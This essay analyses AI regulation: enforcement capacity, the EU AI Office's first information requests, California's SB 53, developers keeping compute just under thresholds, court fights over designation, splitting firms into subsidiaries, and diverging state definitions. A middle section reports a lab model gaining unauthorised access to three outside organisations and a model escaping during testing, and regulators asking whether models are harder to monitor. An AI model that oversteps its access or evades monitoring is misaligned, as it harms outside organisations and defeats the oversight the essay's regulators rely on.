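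A use-based law would cover many more companies. Suppose it covers 20,000 deployers and the agency spends two working days a year on each. That comes to 40,000 days, or about 180 full-time staff, and two days would barely be enough to read a company's documents and make a few calls. With the same 180 people, the agency could assign 20 supervisors to each of nine frontier developers.

In practice, no agency inspects every deployer. The EU leaves most high-risk systems to national authorities, which can divide the work by sector, and providers of most systems on the Annex III list will have to register them in an EU database. Firm C, the bank, already has a supervisor that examines its lending, so checking one more model adds little work. An employer with 60 staff has no equivalent supervisor. Enforcement against companies like that will mostly follow complaints, and people can complain only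 if the law requires somebody to tell them that a machine was involved. Colorado's notices to applicants therefore help the agency find violations.

Britain, unlike the EU, has a large expert staff but no regulatory perimeter. Its AI Security Institute started with £100 million, more than twice the EU AI Office's €46.5 million, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. At least two of the EU's staff left to join the institute in 2025. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, but that it has no legal power to make companies share those models and its access to them has been under threat. The institute's record suggests that expertise can achieve a good deal while companies cooperate, but a legal perimeter matters most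 once they stop.

### The EU's first enforcement actions

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them. In serious cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as its spokesman Thomas Regnier reminded developers in September (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The maximum fine is 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $10 billion could therefore be fined up to $300 million. Firm B, with revenue of $40 million, could be fined up to €15 million, more than a third of its annual revenue.

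The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler notes that it called them "simple" requests, and that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. According to Euractiv, the Commission asked how developers protect their models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It did not write to every provider about safety, because it had already been in close contact with some. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send another request under threat of a fine.

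Some of the requests concern OpenAI's Hugging Face incident and another from that summer, in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office asked for more after finding the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of reporting by Euronews. By late November the Commission had sent both companies further questions. According to Uuk, these covered how many incidents had happened, where they affected the EU, what the companies had changed in response, and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor.

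These cases have already led to a dispute about the perimeter. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing. As with internal use, a company might argue that a model still being tested is not on the market. The Commission can keep asking questions without settling whether the Act applies, and companies may prefer to answer them. The dispute would matter much more if the Commission tried to fine a company and the company went to court.

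So far the public record consists only of requests, and the November letter to EU leaders urges the Commission to follow them up with evaluations, removal from the market and fines where necessary. Four months is too short to judge the system, but the record shows that a compute-based perimeter let a small office identify within weeks whom to question. It also shows that the hardest legal dispute has been over timing, with little argument about the number of operations.

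### California's Attorney General

SB 53 created no new enforcement agency. Developers report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, and only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. Ziosi and colleagues describe the law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and letting government bodies verify it. The Attorney General can issue subpoenas under general state law and receive whistleblower reports, but SB 53 does not provide for routine laboratory inspections.

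SB 53's civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers. A start-up that has passed 10^26 operations but has less than $500 million in revenue therefore has duties under the law but does not face that penalty for ignoring them. The legislature may have meant to be lenient towards small companies, but this leaves the state with little leverage over a well-funded laboratory with no revenue.

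The Attorney General does not appear to have brought a case under SB 53 so far. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that the company's safety framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the group had misread the framework. Both sides accepted that the law covered OpenAI, so the dispute was about what the company had promised. Most disputes under SB 53 will probably be of this kind, because the law covers a handful of very large companies. Companies near the edge of the law's scope, such as a firm that has fine-tuned somebody else's model, will be the main ones to contest coverage.

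### Do companies rearrange themselves to stay outside?

Charles Goodhart's *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (2008) argues that effective regulation reduces what regulated firms can earn, so business moves to substitutes just outside the boundary. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks held large amounts of mortgage-related assets in separate investment vehicles, which needed less capital than the banks themselves. When investors stopped funding the vehicles, banks had to rescue them. Citigroup took back $49 billion of such assets in December 2007. The banks had still been exposed to the risk, but supervisors had seen less of it.

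The first half of this argument applies well to AI. If duties make a large developer slower or more expensive, some research and some customers will move to smaller companies or to open-weight models. The second half, that Goodhart's boundary is dangerous partly because frightened investors rush back to regulated firms in a crisis, applies less well because AI has no obvious equivalent of a bank run.

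Many French labour laws, including rules on works councils and profit-sharing, start to apply when a firm has 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) examined French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found a cluster just below 50 employees and a sharp drop in the number of firms at 50. It estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. The estimated loss to the whole economy was 3.4 per cent of GDP if wages could not easily fall and 0.9 per cent if they could, partly because productive firms stayed small.

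Some of the firms clustered just below a size threshold may actually be above it. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu compared different official records and found signs that firms under-report their size around such thresholds. An AI regulator would have to watch both for developers that really stop training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations and for developers that train further but count operations in a way that keeps the reported total below the threshold.

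Stopping just short of a compute threshold costs a developer very little. The formula from Ho and colleagues gives the loss in capability from training less, and dividing that by the best score's yearly rise of about 0.55 converts it into time behind the frontier:

| Planned training compute | Reduced to | Loss in capability score | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 × 10^26 | 9.9 × 10^25 | 0.010 | About a week |
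| 2 × 10^26 | 10^26 | 0.116 | About 11 weeks |
| 10^27 | 10^26 | 0.387 | About 8 months |

A developer near the compute threshold could stay under it by giving up a week's progress, while one well above it would fall far behind its competitors. Second-tier companies are therefore the most likely to avoid the threshold. Firm B, at 2 × 10^25 operations, could have escaped the EU's presumption by halving its training run, which would have set it back about 11 weeks. That might be worthwhile for a start-up facing the full systemic-risk duties, but it would make little sense under SB 53, which imposes only light duties on developers below the revenue threshold.

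Nobody can yet check whether AI developers cluster below thresholds as French firms do. Garicano and colleagues had records of a whole country's firms, but only a few dozen models are near any AI threshold, and most of their developers keep training compute secret. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect developers to exploit unclear counting rules to stay just under the threshold. They expect regulators to respond by auditing training practices, which they think would burden both regulators and developers without making anyone safer.

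### What happens when a company fights its designation

The United States and the EU have both tried to bring named companies under stricter supervision, with opposite results in court. After the financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council and let it designate nonbank financial companies for stricter supervision if their failure could threaten the economy. The council designated four: AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife.

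MetLife, an insurer, sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge cancelled its designation, 15 months after the council had made it. The judge found that the council had departed from its own published guidance by not assessing how likely MetLife was to get into financial trouble, and that it had refused to consider what designation would cost the company. The government appealed but dropped the case in January 2018. The council released GE Capital after the company cut its assets by more than half. By October 2018 the council had also released the other two, so none of the four remained under this kind of supervision.

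An AI agency that designates companies individually could fail in the same way. It would need to follow its own criteria closely, explain each step and probably address costs, and a model could be obsolete before a case of that length ended. GE Capital's exit is a more encouraging precedent, because a company that shrinks to escape a rule about size may have become less dangerous. That is less certain in AI, since a developer can train smaller models and still gain capability from better algorithms.

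The EU's Digital Services Act instead uses a numerical threshold. Platforms must publish their user figures, and the Commission designates those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Zalando, an online fashion retailer, argued that only about 31 million of its more than 83 million users counted, because the law concerns content from outside sellers and much of what Zalando sells is its own stock. The EU's General Court ruled in September 2025 that the Commission could count them all, because Zalando could not show which users had seen outside sellers' content. Amazon challenged the threshold itself, arguing that online shops do not pose the risks the law is aimed at, and lost in November 2025. Both companies said they would appeal.

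These rulings suggest that a numerical presumption is easier to defend than a case-by-case judgment, at least in Europe. That is encouraging for the AI Act's compute threshold, because a provider with poor records would be in a similar position to Zalando. The Commission's power to designate models below the threshold may be harder to defend, because it requires a judgment more like the one in MetLife's case. The legal systems also differ, and an American judge might not have accepted the Commission's approach to uncertain numbers.

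Companies can still challenge a regulator's counting method. In September 2025, the same court annulled the supervisory fees charged to Meta and TikTok under the Digital Services Act, because the Commission had set out its method for calculating user numbers in individual decisions instead of the more formal legal act the law required. The parallel with AI is loose, because the AI Act does not clearly require such an act for counting training compute. But the Commission's rules on synthetic data and abandoned experiments are in guidelines that do not bind the courts, and a provider just above 10^25 operations would have good reason to challenge them.

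### Splitting a company to stay below the line

Developers can avoid a company trigger in a different way, by splitting their spending among subsidiaries. If a law covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on frontier research, a developer that spends $1.8 billion could create three subsidiaries that spend $600 million each, and none would be covered.

Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law has long dealt with such manoeuvres, and they list four techniques:

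- Veil piercing lets a court hold owners responsible for a company's obligations when they have abused its separate legal identity.
- Substantive consolidation lets a bankruptcy court pool the assets and debts of related companies as if they were one.
- The integrated enterprise test in labour law treats companies as a single employer if they share operations, management, ownership and control of staff.
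- Common-control tests in banking regulation look at who can direct a company. Under US law, for example, owning 25 per cent of any class of a bank's voting shares counts as control.

The last two suit an AI law best. American courts already use the integrated enterprise test to add up employees when a law exempts small employers, which is almost the same problem as adding up research budgets. Courts apply veil piercing and substantive consolidation only in exceptional cases, usually after a company has failed to pay somebody, so a regulator could not rely on them to establish coverage before harm occurs.

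Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that splitting would be obvious in an industry with so few companies at the frontier. That is convincing for the three subsidiaries but less so for looser arrangements. Suppose a developer spends $800 million itself, buys 20 per cent of a start-up, and gives it $400 million worth of computing time in return for access to its research. Together they spend $1.2 billion, but the stake is below 25 per cent and the start-up has its own managers and other investors. A regulator would have to show that the developer had a controlling influence, which could take years.

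A legislature could count money that a company pays others for frontier research as the company's own spending. The law would then cover the arrangement without the agency having to find that the company controls the groups it pays. The rule could also discourage large companies from funding independent safety research, unless the law exempted that funding.

A developer could try to avoid a revenue test by moving its models to a smaller subsidiary, so SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliates too. Using a subsidiary usually doesn't avoid a trigger based on use, because a subsidiary that screens job applicants is covered whatever its size. It doesn't avoid a compute trigger either, because the model's training compute stays the same.

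### One model, different answers in different states

California, New York and Illinois all use a threshold of 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the states could still differ on technical questions about how to count those operations, so a model could be covered in one state and not in another.

Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 3 × 10^25 to generate synthetic data for it. A state that counts both would reach 1.1 × 10^26 and treat the model as a frontier model, but a state that counts only the training would not. SB 53's list of what to count does not mention synthetic data, and three attorneys general and three court systems could each interpret similar wording differently.

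Other questions will become harder as the technology changes. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask what should happen if models keep learning after release. If a state counts the compute used for this later learning, a model might cross the threshold months after customers began using it. A state that ignores that compute would never cover the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine that a covered model discovers a much more efficient design, which the developer then uses to train a new model below the threshold. One state might cover the new model because of where its design came from, while another might consider only its own training compute.

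The differences would become larger and more deliberate if California adopted AB 1 and lowered its threshold to 10^25 operations. Firm A's newest model, trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, would then be a frontier model in California but not in New York or Illinois. Illinois's independent auditors would have no duty to examine it as a frontier model, even if California's evaluators had found something alarming.

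The harm from differing state definitions depends on the duty. A developer that must publish a safety framework for California will probably publish the same one everywhere, so New York officials can read it too. Conflicts over audits, incident reports and penalties are more serious, because each state can act only on models inside its own perimeter. A single federal definition would remove these conflicts, but any mistake in it would apply nationwide. States could also agree on how to count compute while keeping their own thresholds, so that a developer would need to calculate only one figure for each model.
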